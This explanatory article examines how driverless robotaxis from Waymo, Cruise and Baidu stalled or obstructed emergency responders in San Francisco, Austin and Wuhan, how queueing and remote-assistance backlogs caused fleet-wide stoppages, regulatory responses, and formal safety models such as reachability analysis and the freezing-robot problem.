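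Waymo also did not say how long the stops lasted. Even at the two-minute minimum, they add up to 53 hours. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative had refused to give the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the number three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it still declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

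### What the city recorded

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency also filed the comments on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency management departments. The city considers 42 an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also concedes that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

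Three of the incidents affected the fire department:

| Dispatched | Emergency | Effect of the Waymo car |
|---|---|---|
| 2:18 p.m. | The substation fire that caused the power cut | Firefighters had to move the car to make room for more units |
| 5:14 p.m. | Ambulance call near Natoma and 7th Streets | Ambulance arrived 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | Building fire in Chinatown | An additional fire unit could not get past; the first had arrived within four minutes |

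The city did not report whether these delays made anyone's injuries or either fire worse. Waymo's cars also blocked city buses or trams in seven incidents, one of which lasted 41 minutes.

Waymo's hotline for emergency services that need a car moved became a second bottleneck. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Calls to 911 were about 40% above average that day, so dispatchers had little time to spare. The hotline had also failed during an emergency in June 2025, so the surge in December can't fully explain its failure.

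The two accounts differ on how many cars emergency workers moved by hand. Waymo knew of two, while the city had records of at least four. Waymo's statement that its cars had no notable trouble before 5 p.m. also slightly understates the earlier problems. Firefighters found a car in their way at 2:20 p.m., and ten minutes later a resident reported another at an intersection with a dark signal, according to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*. These were isolated cases long before the backlog formed, and most of the fleet may well have been driving normally.

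Most of the city's reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips, but the cars still had to park or return to a depot, and many would have had to cross more dark intersections on the way. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes a widely shared video of Waymo cars jammed outside one of the company's depots. It also quotes text messages in which the mayor told Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine, and she replied at 8:24 p.m. that all the locations he had sent were clear.

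### How a backlog forms

A brief check by a remote assistant can stop a car for many minutes if requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that cars send 60 requests a minute and remote assistants can answer 40. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 requests are waiting. If staff answer them in order, a car that sends a new request at that point waits about 15 minutes for a response.

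If requests arrive at a rate *λ* and staff answer them at a lower rate *μ*, the backlog after time *t* is (*λ* − *μ*)*t*, and a new request waits (*λ* − *μ*)*t*/*μ*.

| Requests per minute (capacity 40) | Waiting after 30 minutes | Delay for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 45 | 150 | Nearly 4 minutes |
| 50 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 60 | 600 | 15 minutes |

The delay is negligible until requests arrive faster than staff can handle them. It then grows quickly, and it continues after requests slow down. If requests fell from 60 a minute to 30 after half an hour, staff would need another hour to clear the backlog.

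The calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a waiting car sends no new ones. If each car in a fleet of 800 sends a request after about 13 minutes of driving, the fleet sends 60 requests a minute at first. The queue then levels off at about 270 cars, because the remaining 530 send only as many requests as the staff can answer. At that point a third of the fleet is standing still, and each car waits nearly seven minutes for a reply. These figures exclude any cars stuck behind the waiting ones.

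On an ordinary day, cars request help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked lorry or a burst water main, and the number of requests stays close to average. In the power cut, hundreds of cars with the same software requested help for the same reason within a few hours. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. A check that is harmless in one car can fail across a fleet, because each car depends on help that the others are requesting too. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal the problem. Human drivers also hesitate at dark signals, but each decides alone, sometimes badly, without waiting in a shared queue.

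Waymo reported having 70 assistants on duty in February. If it had about as many in December, and all of them served the affected area, there was one for every 12 cars there. Waymo's product director told the March hearing that the company can bring in more assistants when demand rises. But keeping enough staff ready for a surge that comes once every few years is expensive, and the number needed grows with the fleet. Reducing the number of questions is cheaper. A single message that a district has no power could answer hundreds of them, and Waymo has since made a similar change to its software.

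### What outside engineers criticised

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and he thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The timeline mostly supports him. Waymo was still telling journalists at 4 p.m. that its cars were serving the city, and it kept the service running for almost an hour after requests surged.

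However, the software was also partly responsible. The backlog would have done much less harm if the cars had waited at the kerb instead of in traffic lanes and intersections, and where a car waits is a design decision. Smith wants the minimal risk condition to address this problem.

Smith also speculated that Waymo had handled its queue of requests for help badly. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If five are stuck in a line, helping the fifth achieves nothing until the first moves, so staff who answer requests in order of arrival may waste much of their effort. His other guesses were that the cars had lost their wireless connection or had rejected the advice they received.

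Some evidence suggests that cars lost their connection. Two days after the power cut, a Waymo spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that its effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks. Yet in its blog post the next day and its filing in January, Waymo blamed only the number of requests. The cause matters because extra staff can't help a car that has no signal.

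William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo, arguing that its cars could have cleared the jams if the company had let them proceed without asking a person first. He and the critics agree that this confirmation step caused the delay. Whether removing it would have been safe depends on how often an assistant correctly tells a car not to cross, a figure Waymo has not published. If that almost never happens, the checks slow the cars for little benefit.

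### Lost connections in San Francisco and Wuhan

Cruise had a smaller stoppage in August 2023, one day after the CPUC allowed it and Waymo to charge fares across San Francisco at all hours. AllSides' *San Francisco's robotaxi experiment is getting out of hand* (2023) reports that a music festival in the west of the city caused wireless problems, and that Cruise cars in the North Beach neighbourhood lost contact with their central office and held up traffic.

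A much larger stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer's figure of at least 100 cars. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, with passengers inside and traffic passing on both sides.

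The cause of the Wuhan outage is still unclear. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that a recorded message in the cars cited a "network issue" and that a Tongji University professor also suspected a communication breakdown. Baidu had still not explained the failure in late April, when The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported that regulators had stopped issuing new permits.

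If the network did fail, Wuhan is a second example of a single cause stopping a whole fleet, though the cars' software may have had no trouble interpreting the road. A car with working sensors could in principle pull over to the kerb without a connection. So either the fault also disabled the driving software, in which case stopping may have been the only option, or Baidu had chosen a fallback that was too simple for a ring road.

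### The Presidio on 4 July 2026

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stuck in and around the Presidio, the park at the southern end of the Golden Gate Bridge, as large crowds came to watch fireworks over the bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing, and that nobody was hurt. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 others blocked the show's only parking area for hours.

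The flat batteries are weak evidence about how cautious the cars were. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the batteries died while the cars were stuck in heavy traffic. An automated car uses power for its computers and sensors even when it isn't moving, so a long enough jam will drain the battery. Waymo could have avoided this by sending only well-charged cars or withdrawing them earlier, without changing any assumption about other road users.

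According to Gazetteer SF, other cars blocked the road even though they still had charge. In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, the mayor wrote that the cars had struggled with growing traffic and crowds even before the fireworks, and that some later got stuck in travel lanes and trapped shuttle buses. Caution is a plausible explanation, because a car that yields to every pedestrian who might step out will hardly move through a crowd leaving a fireworks show. But this is a guess, since Waymo has published no logs or stop counts for that night.

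It's also unclear how much of the jam Waymo's cars caused. Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo for several key obstructions, but *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) points out that more people came than the city expected, many of them in their own cars. Some Waymo cars were also not cautious enough that weekend. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that at least two drove over lit fireworks in the road, and one caught fire.

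These stoppages have not prevented Waymo from expanding. San Diego's transit agency objected to the company's plans, warning that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks and citing the December power cut. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions, then approved the expansion in August. They ruled that the agency's objection was outside their review, and that whether the cars could drive safely was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles.

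### When staying put is dangerous, and when moving is

When NHTSA closed its Cruise investigation, it concluded that the risk from an immobilised car depended heavily on where the car had stopped and how visible it was. It noted that the hazard lights on Cruise's cars came on automatically. None of the immobilisations it reviewed had led to a crash or injury. Cruise's recall covered only braking, so the agency required no remedy for immobilisation.

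That finding is reassuring about city streets, but NHTSA did not publish how many incidents it had reviewed. It also looked for crashes and injuries, so a car that delayed an ambulance without hitting anything would have counted as harmless. A stopped car is harder to avoid at higher speeds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 25 metres to stop from 40 km/h and nearly 70 metres from 80 km/h. A car stopped in a middle lane is therefore much more dangerous on a ring road like those in Wuhan, even with its hazard lights on. The Next Web describes a video from that night that appeared to show a resulting collision.

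Staying put can still be the right choice, as a Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. OccupySF's *'Stuck and Confused' Waymo Robotaxis Snarl San Francisco Traffic During Massive Blackout* reports that it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and that she was critically injured. When Cruise recalled its cars the following month, it said the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and so tried to get out of traffic.

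Pulling over is usually a better minimal risk condition than stopping in a lane, and in Wuhan it would probably have been safer. Here, pulling over caused further injury that staying put would have avoided, though the woman would still have suffered the first two impacts. The car could not establish where she was, and after hitting something, it should have allowed for the possibility that a person was underneath. At a dark signal, the main danger is cross traffic, which the car's sensors can usually detect. Keeping a car still after a collision also holds up little traffic overall, because collisions are rare, whereas a car driving through a blackout may reach another dark signal within minutes.

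## Robotaxis in the way of emergency responders

San Francisco firefighters were writing reports about robotaxis more than three years before the power cut. Just after 4 a.m. on 5 April 2022, Engine 12 was on its way to a fire with its lights and siren on when it came up behind a rubbish lorry stopped in its lane. The engine's driver would normally have pulled round it, but an oncoming driverless Cruise car stopped alongside the lorry and blocked the way. Stopping for a siren is a sensible default, but in this case it meant the engine could not move until the lorry's driver came running back.

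### Who counted the incidents

That account comes from the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* forms, which crews filled in and senior officers annotated. The forms describe about 68 incidents between April 2022 and 21 August 2023. Crews reported whatever they thought had interfered with their work, including cars that got in the way of a truck returning to its station and one that drove through the spray at a hose drill. In one form, a person in the driver's seat of a Cruise car waved at the firefighters but did not move. Mission Local (2023) reports that the department renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" in June 2023.

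The forms cover eight incidents in July 2023 and 19 in the first three weeks of August. The companies were running more cars, and in late April a senior officer who believed many incidents were going unreported had ordered commanders to make sure crews wrote them up. Both may have contributed to the increase. The department was also campaigning against the companies' expansion, but its crews saw the incidents themselves, and most forms give a time and place that a company could check against its logs.

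*Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by the city's fire, police and transport officials to state regulators, gives a much larger citywide figure of almost 600 reported incidents of all kinds since driverless operations began. The officials thought this was probably a fraction of the true total, because Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly or impeded responders.

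The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports 7 million driverless miles in the city in 2022. That figure probably includes test cars with a person at the wheel, since Cruise had claimed fewer than 700,000 fully autonomous miles by that December. Dividing the fire department's incidents by the SFCTA figure would greatly understate the driverless cars' incident rate.

Austin's transportation department collects reports from residents and city staff, including police and firefighters. Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) counted 73 complaints from July 2023 to December 2024, 31 of them from fire and police officials. The Austin Chronicle later reported a total of 248 on the city's public dashboard and noted that nobody independently verifies the reports.

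CNN's 2026 investigation covered more cities but used a looser definition of an incident. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that CNN found hundreds of alleged incidents in government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and social media videos. Some involved obstructed responders, and others involved flooded streets, construction zones and close calls with cyclists. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That may well be true, but most rides never come near an emergency, so the fraction doesn't show how often Waymo's cars obstruct the responders they encounter.

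| Record | What counted | Incidents | Miles or fleet size |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Fire Department, April 2022 to August 2023 | Anything a crew thought had interfered | About 68 | No matching mileage |
| City of San Francisco, to August 2023 | Any incident reported to the city | Almost 600 | No matching mileage |
| Austin, July 2023 to December 2024 | Complaints from the public and city staff | 73 | About 125 cars in September 2023 |
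| Austin dashboard, 2023 to spring 2026 | Collisions, near misses, stalled cars, ignored police directions | 248 | Not given |
| CNN, 2026 | Alleged incidents of many kinds, in several cities | Hundreds | "Millions of rides" |

The Austin fleet size, which covers three companies, comes from Axios' *Complaints mount as robotaxis roll through Austin streets* (2023). None of these records can be used to calculate an incident rate, and they can't be added together or ranked against each other.

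### Cars that froze and cars that drove in

The San Francisco forms are detailed enough to separate two opposite failures. In roughly 40 of the 68 incidents, the car's main fault was stopping in the way and staying there. In about 16, it kept going when it should have stopped or kept its distance. In the remaining dozen or so it did both, typically by driving into a scene and then stopping there. Some cases could go in either group, but stopping is clearly the more common complaint.

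Only the cases where a car froze can count as excess caution, and not all of them do. On 5 June 2023, a Waymo car stopped across the doors of Station 2 while Engine 2 was trying to leave for a patient who was short of breath. The passenger got out, and the car took more than two minutes to move. It may simply have ended the trip in a bad place. Two days later, another Waymo blocked the same doors for over eight minutes, and the engine never reached that medical call.

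Some robotaxis drove into emergency scenes because they were not cautious enough or did not recognise what was in front of them. On 21 March 2023, during a windstorm, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape on Clay Street, caught a fallen trolley wire on their roofs and dragged it uphill for half a block. The transit agency had already cut the power, but the crew noted that a live wire would have been much more dangerous. In August 2023, a Cruise car ran over a charged hose at a vehicle fire on Silver Avenue, where every human driver had made a U-turn to avoid the scene. The car then stopped around the corner and blocked that street for about 45 minutes.

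Once a car was inside a scene, crews often wanted it to stay still, because firefighters can work round a parked car but not safely next to one that may lurch forward. They put wheel chocks under two cars that kept creeping towards hoses, and in July 2023 a crew left a traffic cone on a Cruise car's bonnet until a person arrived to drive it away.

### Why ordinary assumptions fail at a fire

A robotaxi's planning software is normally designed for traffic that keeps to its lanes and obeys the lights, and for obstructions that are temporary or can be driven around. At a fire, one engine may reverse down the wrong side of the street while another stands across two lanes. A car could physically drive over a fire hose, but it must treat the hose as impassable because it may be supplying water to firefighters inside a building.

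Emergency lights can also keep a robotaxi from moving out of the way. Yielding to an emergency vehicle usually means stopping until it has passed, but on a narrow street or outside a fire station, the stopped car can block the vehicle it is waiting for. In at least five of the San Francisco incidents, crews or police turned off their warning lights to try to get a robotaxi moving, which didn't always work. In August 2023, a Cruise car stopped outside the station on Stanyan Street and kept Truck 12 from leaving for an alarm. The car eventually drove away after the truck switched off all its lights.

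Robotaxis can also stop too close behind a fire truck. Stopping two or three metres behind another vehicle is normal in a queue, but firefighters need room to pull ground ladders out of the back of a ladder truck. Two forms from August 2023 describe Cruise cars that left too little room to remove the ladders, though neither alarm turned out to require them.

On 14 July 2023 a stopped Cruise car hindered the response to a serious fire. Truck 5 arrived on Post Street before 4 a.m. to find flames coming out of a top-floor window of a fully occupied apartment building. The car had stopped in the middle of the street with its hazard lights on, blocking both places where the truck could have raised its main ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then parked on the far side of the fire and started work without that ladder. The Cruise car then drove on. This is one of the shortest delays in the file,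 but the crew lost their best means of reaching the top floor. The form records no injury as a result.

People at these scenes also direct traffic by hand. According to The Austin Chronicle, an Austin police lieutenant told a city hearing in April 2026 that the cars complied more with traffic signals than with officers, and that his department had noticed the problem in July 2023. Trusting the light is right at an ordinary junction, and a car that obeyed any waving pedestrian would be easy to hijack or send into danger. The software therefore has to work out who has authority as well as what the gesture means.

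### The ambulance on Harrison Street

The most serious claim of harm concerns a pedestrian who died on the night of 14 August 2023. In two forms, one ambulance's crew described the scene at Harrison and 7th Streets in San Francisco. Harrison has four lanes, all running west. The pedestrian lay in the two left lanes, where a fire engine and a police car were shielding him from traffic. Two Cruise cars had stopped in the two right lanes.

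According to the forms, the Cruise cars were still there when the crew loaded the patient. Police tried and failed to take manual control of them. The crew then had to find an officer to move the police car, and left by the route it had blocked. The patient died in hospital 20 to 30 minutes after arriving. According to one form, the delay, "no matter how minimal", contributed to a poor outcome.

Cruise disputed nearly all of this. In a statement printed in KTVU's *San Francisco Fire Department says Cruise cars hindered life-saving efforts*, it said that one car had left as soon as the light turned green, and that the other had stopped to yield to responders who were directing traffic. Cruise said the lane to the right of that car stayed open throughout and that other vehicles used it, including another ambulance. It also said the patient's ambulance left as soon as he was on board.

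The two sides therefore disagree about whether a lane was open, which video from the cars should be able to settle. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, retitled the case to say that later reports had cleared Cruise of fault. It also lists an article reporting that a city bus had hit the man, which bears on who caused his injuries but not on whether the ambulance had to wait.

The claim that the cars contributed to his death is weak. Nobody had measured the delay when the crew wrote the forms, and a note on one form shows an official still trying to find out how long it was. The patient was already barely breathing, and the crew could feel no pulse in his limbs. But in both accounts, at least one driverless car had stopped in a live lane beside him. The forms give no reason for the stop, so only Cruise's statement suggests that the car stopped as a precaution around the responders.

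### The Austin shooting

On 1 March 2026, a gunman in downtown Austin killed three people and injured 15. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route. A police officer got into the car and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026).

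A longer obstruction followed nearby. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymo cars were queuing at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances backed up behind them. For several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, firefighters and police waved at the cars to continue south. The cars moved only after responders reached Waymo's remote assistance.

City staff had expected Waymo to draw a *geofence*, a boundary on the map that its cars must stay outside, about 1,000 feet (300 metres) around the scene. The geofence came late and was much smaller. Eight minutes passed between the first call and the blockage on Nueces, so a prompt geofence could have kept that car away without the car having to interpret the scene.

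An official quoted in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) said the next day that responders had resolved the problem without a significant effect on patient care. The Chronicle reports the same assurance about the car on Nueces, but not about the queue at Guadalupe. Waymo sent nobody to the April hearing. It told the Chronicle that it had already answered the city's questions and given officials a confidential account, including planned improvements to its emergency procedures.

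### Training, and taking the wheel

By August 2023, Waymo had trained 2,500 emergency responders, more than 900 of them in San Francisco. Nicholson and colleagues complained that each company ran its own course, with no common standard, and that the courses did not address the problems crews were having. They wanted the companies to train the cars and the remote staff instead. When the city and the companies reviewed a sample of incidents, Cruise and Waymo both cited errors by remote advisers. An officer directing traffic also can't leave the junction to talk to someone about one car.

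The incidents recorded on the forms explain why crews were frustrated. In April 2023, firefighters woke the passenger of a car that was blocking a narrow street, but a Waymo representative refused to let them move it. On 9 May, a Waymo attendant told a firefighter that neither of them could move the car outside Station 5, and the window began to close while the firefighter was still leaning through it. This had changed by 5 August, at least for Waymo. A crew fighting a car fire got into a Waymo that had stopped between the fire and their engine, put it into manual mode and drove it away.

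Responders have since relied on driving robotaxis manually. After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building in 2026, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). This is better than waiting for a roadside crew, but it takes a trained person away from the emergency. It also won't work for a vehicle with no steering wheel, such as Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi.

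### What regulators have demanded

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to every developer of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other responders. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, wrote that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He rejected the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the problem a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the system's design falls short even when nothing has broken.

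NHTSA said it would schedule meetings with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It did not give the number of incidents or name a company, although Axios considered Waymo the obvious target in *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). The letter also sets no maximum time for a car to get out of the way. At the time, NHTSA had not opened a defect investigation into the issue. Such an investigation would have let it demand logs, as it did from Cruise and Zoox. In its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA said it had started work on performance standards for automated vehicles and on new guidance for developers.

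California has more specific rules, some of which took effect on 1 July 2026. Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the company that operates a driverless car, as there is no driver to ticket. A human driver in the state who fails to yield to an emergency vehicle pays $490 and gets a point on their licence. The rules also limit how long companies may take to respond to emergency officials, and let those officials order cars out of an area electronically.

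An order to clear an area helps with both kinds of failure, since a car that stays away can't freeze at the scene or drive over a hose. But somebody has to draw the boundary and send it during the first minutes of an emergency, when most of the vehicles are arriving and dispatchers are busiest. A car already inside the area also has to find a way out, and it may not be able to.

Texas bars its cities from regulating automated vehicles, so Austin depends on the state to do it. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new state requirements for licensing and emergency response plans. In San Francisco, a city supervisor proposed fining companies whose cars impede responders, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

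### Whether the cars are getting better

No published figures show that robotaxis now obstruct responders less often. Waymo told CNN that it had cut the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than half. Most of those calls concern a different problem, such as riders who fall asleep and don't get out, though having fewer of them does free crews for other work.

In Austin, by contrast, reports about Waymo appear to have increased. The city had 19 between July 2023 and December 2024, and Axios counted 172 from July 2024 to early March 2026, about a third of which the city deemed safety issues. But Waymo began carrying Uber's customers there during that time, and without fleet sizes for both periods, the counts don't show whether each car caused more trouble or there were simply more cars. The three fire department incidents in San Francisco during the December 2025 power cut happened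 on too unusual a day to compare with 2023.

Leong (2026) reports in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* that fire and police leaders told regulators that the robotaxi fleets' performance, Waymo's in particular, seemed to be "backsliding". Their view deserves some weight because they deal with the cars every day, but people tend to remember the cars that blocked them better than the many that pulled over.

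Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week* attributes that figure to a Waymo spokesperson and says it covers California alone. If one encounter in 10,000 went badly, that would be five a week, or about 260 a year, enough to give a fire department many incidents to report even though the cars behaved properly 99.99% of the time. To use the figure to calculate the real rate, we would need Waymo to define an encounter and publish how many ended with a car in the way and, separately, how many ended with a car driving into the scene.

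## How formal safety models set the assumptions

Engineers have to express what someone may do next as numbers that a robotaxi's software can check several times a second. Two families of mathematical models do this. *Reachability analysis* computes everywhere other road users could go and keeps the car out of those places. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, assumes that other people stay within set limits and specifies how a car should respond if they do. Cruise and Zoox did not disclose in their public recall filings whether their planners used either. The models therefore can't explain a particular crash, but they show how a car can follow its safety rules exactly and still get hit from behind.

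### Everywhere a person could go

Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich and his co-authors have developed one version of reachability analysis over a series of papers. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff define a road user's *reachable set* as every state, such as a position and speed, that they could be in at a given moment. The set allows for measurement errors and any acceleration within the road user's limits. The software converts it into an *occupancy set*, meaning all the ground the road user might cover. A plan passes the check if the car's occupancy, including possible steering and control errors, never overlaps anyone else's.

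A plan that passes is safe whichever of those movements people choose, so the software doesn't have to predict which one. But the sets grow quickly. Someone who starts from rest and can accelerate at up to *a* in any direction may be anywhere within ½*at*² of the starting point after *t* seconds. Doubling the time quadruples that radius and multiplies the area by 16.

| Time ahead | Pedestrian may be anywhere within | Cyclist may be anywhere within |
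|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.3 m | 1.2 m |
| 2 s | 1.2 m | 4.7 m |
| 3 s | 2.7 m | 10.6 m |
| 5 s | 6.7 m | 29.5 m |

The pedestrian column uses a maximum acceleration of 0.6 m/s² and a top speed of 2 m/s, the limits Pek and Althoff set for their road tests in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. The cyclist column uses the acceleration of 2.36 m/s² that Certad and colleagues measured in Aachen. A real cyclist can't ride sideways, so the set of positions she could reach would be narrower than a circle, but it would extend just as far.

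Suppose pedestrians line both kerbs of a street 10 metres wide. After about 3.6 seconds, the strip in the middle that none of them could have reached is narrower than the BMW 7-series that Pek and Althoff drove. A car at 50 km/h takes 4.6 seconds to stop at a gentle 3 m/s², so a gentle stop fails the check. A hard stop at 7 m/s² takes two seconds and would pass. Pek and colleagues acknowledge that over long planning horizons the unsafe regions can block the whole drivable area.

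### The freezing robot

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the same problem in indoor robots, known as the "freezing robot" problem. When a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive moves. These planners usually use probabilities rather than strict worst cases, but the effect is similar because each person's predicted position becomes more uncertain over time, until the possible positions cover the room.

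Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better prediction isn't enough to cure overcaution. Even if a robot knew exactly where everyone would walk, two people approaching shoulder to shoulder would leave no gap, and the robot would have to go all the way round them. People get through crowds because they make room for one another, so a planner that ignores this will find fewer gaps than exist.

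Trautman tested the idea over 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, a planner that modelled this cooperation did about as well as people driving the robot remotely. A planner that did not model it behaved unsafely more than three times as often. On one run, a robot whose planner assumed no cooperation hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

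Assuming cooperation is riskier for a car than for a slow indoor robot. A car that relies on a pedestrian stepping aside may kill him if he doesn't, whereas the robot will probably do little damage. But human drivers rely on cooperation too. Someone merging into dense traffic counts on the next driver slowing down, and a robotaxi that never assumed cooperation could wait at a busy junction for a very long time.

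### Legal limits and a stored escape plan

Althoff's group guards against only some of what other drivers could physically do. Pek and colleagues start by assuming that drivers obey certain rules: they don't reverse along a lane or move into a lane meant for oncoming traffic, and they stop accelerating at a set speed. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that driver alone. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes how the software computes all the space that other cars could occupy, then cuts away the parts they could reach only by breaking a rule. A more exact cut leaves a smaller region that still contains every legal move, which improves the automated vehicle's chance of finding a way through.

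*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* uses the term "legal safety" for its guarantee that the car never causes an accident, provided that everyone else obeys traffic rules. The method is therefore much closer to assuming reasonable behaviour than the phrase "worst case" suggests. The physical limits are also partly a matter of choice. Pek and Althoff set the maximum acceleration of other vehicles at 5 m/s² for the BMW tests, but at 8 m/s² in their framework paper with Koschi. An ordinary car on a dry road can brake at about 9 m/s².

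The group's other defence against freezing is to keep an escape plan ready at all times, so that the car can carry on until it needs the plan. In each cycle, a fraction of a second long, the system goes through these steps:

1. The ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path, based on what other people will most likely do.
2. The checker works out how far the car could follow that path before losing its last chance to escape.
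3. From that point, it computes a *fail-safe trajectory*, which brakes or swerves clear of everything that others could legally do. The trajectory must end in a state that the car can keep safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
4. If the checker finds such a trajectory, the car drives the first part of the comfortable path and the cycle repeats. If not, the car follows the escape plan it stored in the previous cycle.

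The proof works by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In every later cycle, it has either a newly verified plan or the previous one, which already allowed for whatever has happened since.

Pek and Althoff measured how often such a checker would step in. They recorded four drives by a human driver in a BMW on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and ran the checks afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, the software made 6,157 checks and could not verify the driver's movements in 101 of them, or 1.64%. They reviewed the 101 cases manually and judged 47 interventions justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front. The other 54 were false alarms, mainly because the software lacked right-of-way rules and so allowed for an oncoming car turning left across the BMW's path when the oncoming car had to give way.

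Those 54 failed checks came in clusters, the longest of which lasted 1.75 seconds. Pek and Althoff estimate that this cluster would have slowed the car by 30%, and that passengers would not have noticed immediately. But at that length or shorter, there must have been at least seven clusters in 17 kilometres. A robotaxi that did this would slow down for no reason every two or three kilometres. The study did not test whether the driver behind would notice. Adding the right-of-way rules would presumably remove many of these false alarms.

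*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) is more sceptical. It argues that formalising human traffic rules is much harder than it first appears, and that most such work has covered only simple rules about direction of travel and safe distance. It also objects to keeping the sets small by looking less far ahead, because the planner's behaviour then depends too much on exactly how far ahead it looks. Requiring every escape plan to end in a lasting safe state partly answers that objection, but the car still has to find such a state. The method remains in use, and *SanDRA* (2025) applies it to driving decisions made by a large language model, again with a guarantee that holds only while other people obey the assumed rules.

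Waiting until the last safe moment prevents much needless braking, since most apparent dangers disappear first, but it makes the remaining braking harder. At 50 km/h, with Pek and Althoff's reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking limit of 4 m/s², the car must start responding 28 metres before an obstacle and then brake at the full 4 m/s². Starting to respond 50 metres away would require only 2.1 m/s². Still, this delay is much safer than Uber's one-second suppression, which began only when the car could no longer stop within Uber's braking limits.

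### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

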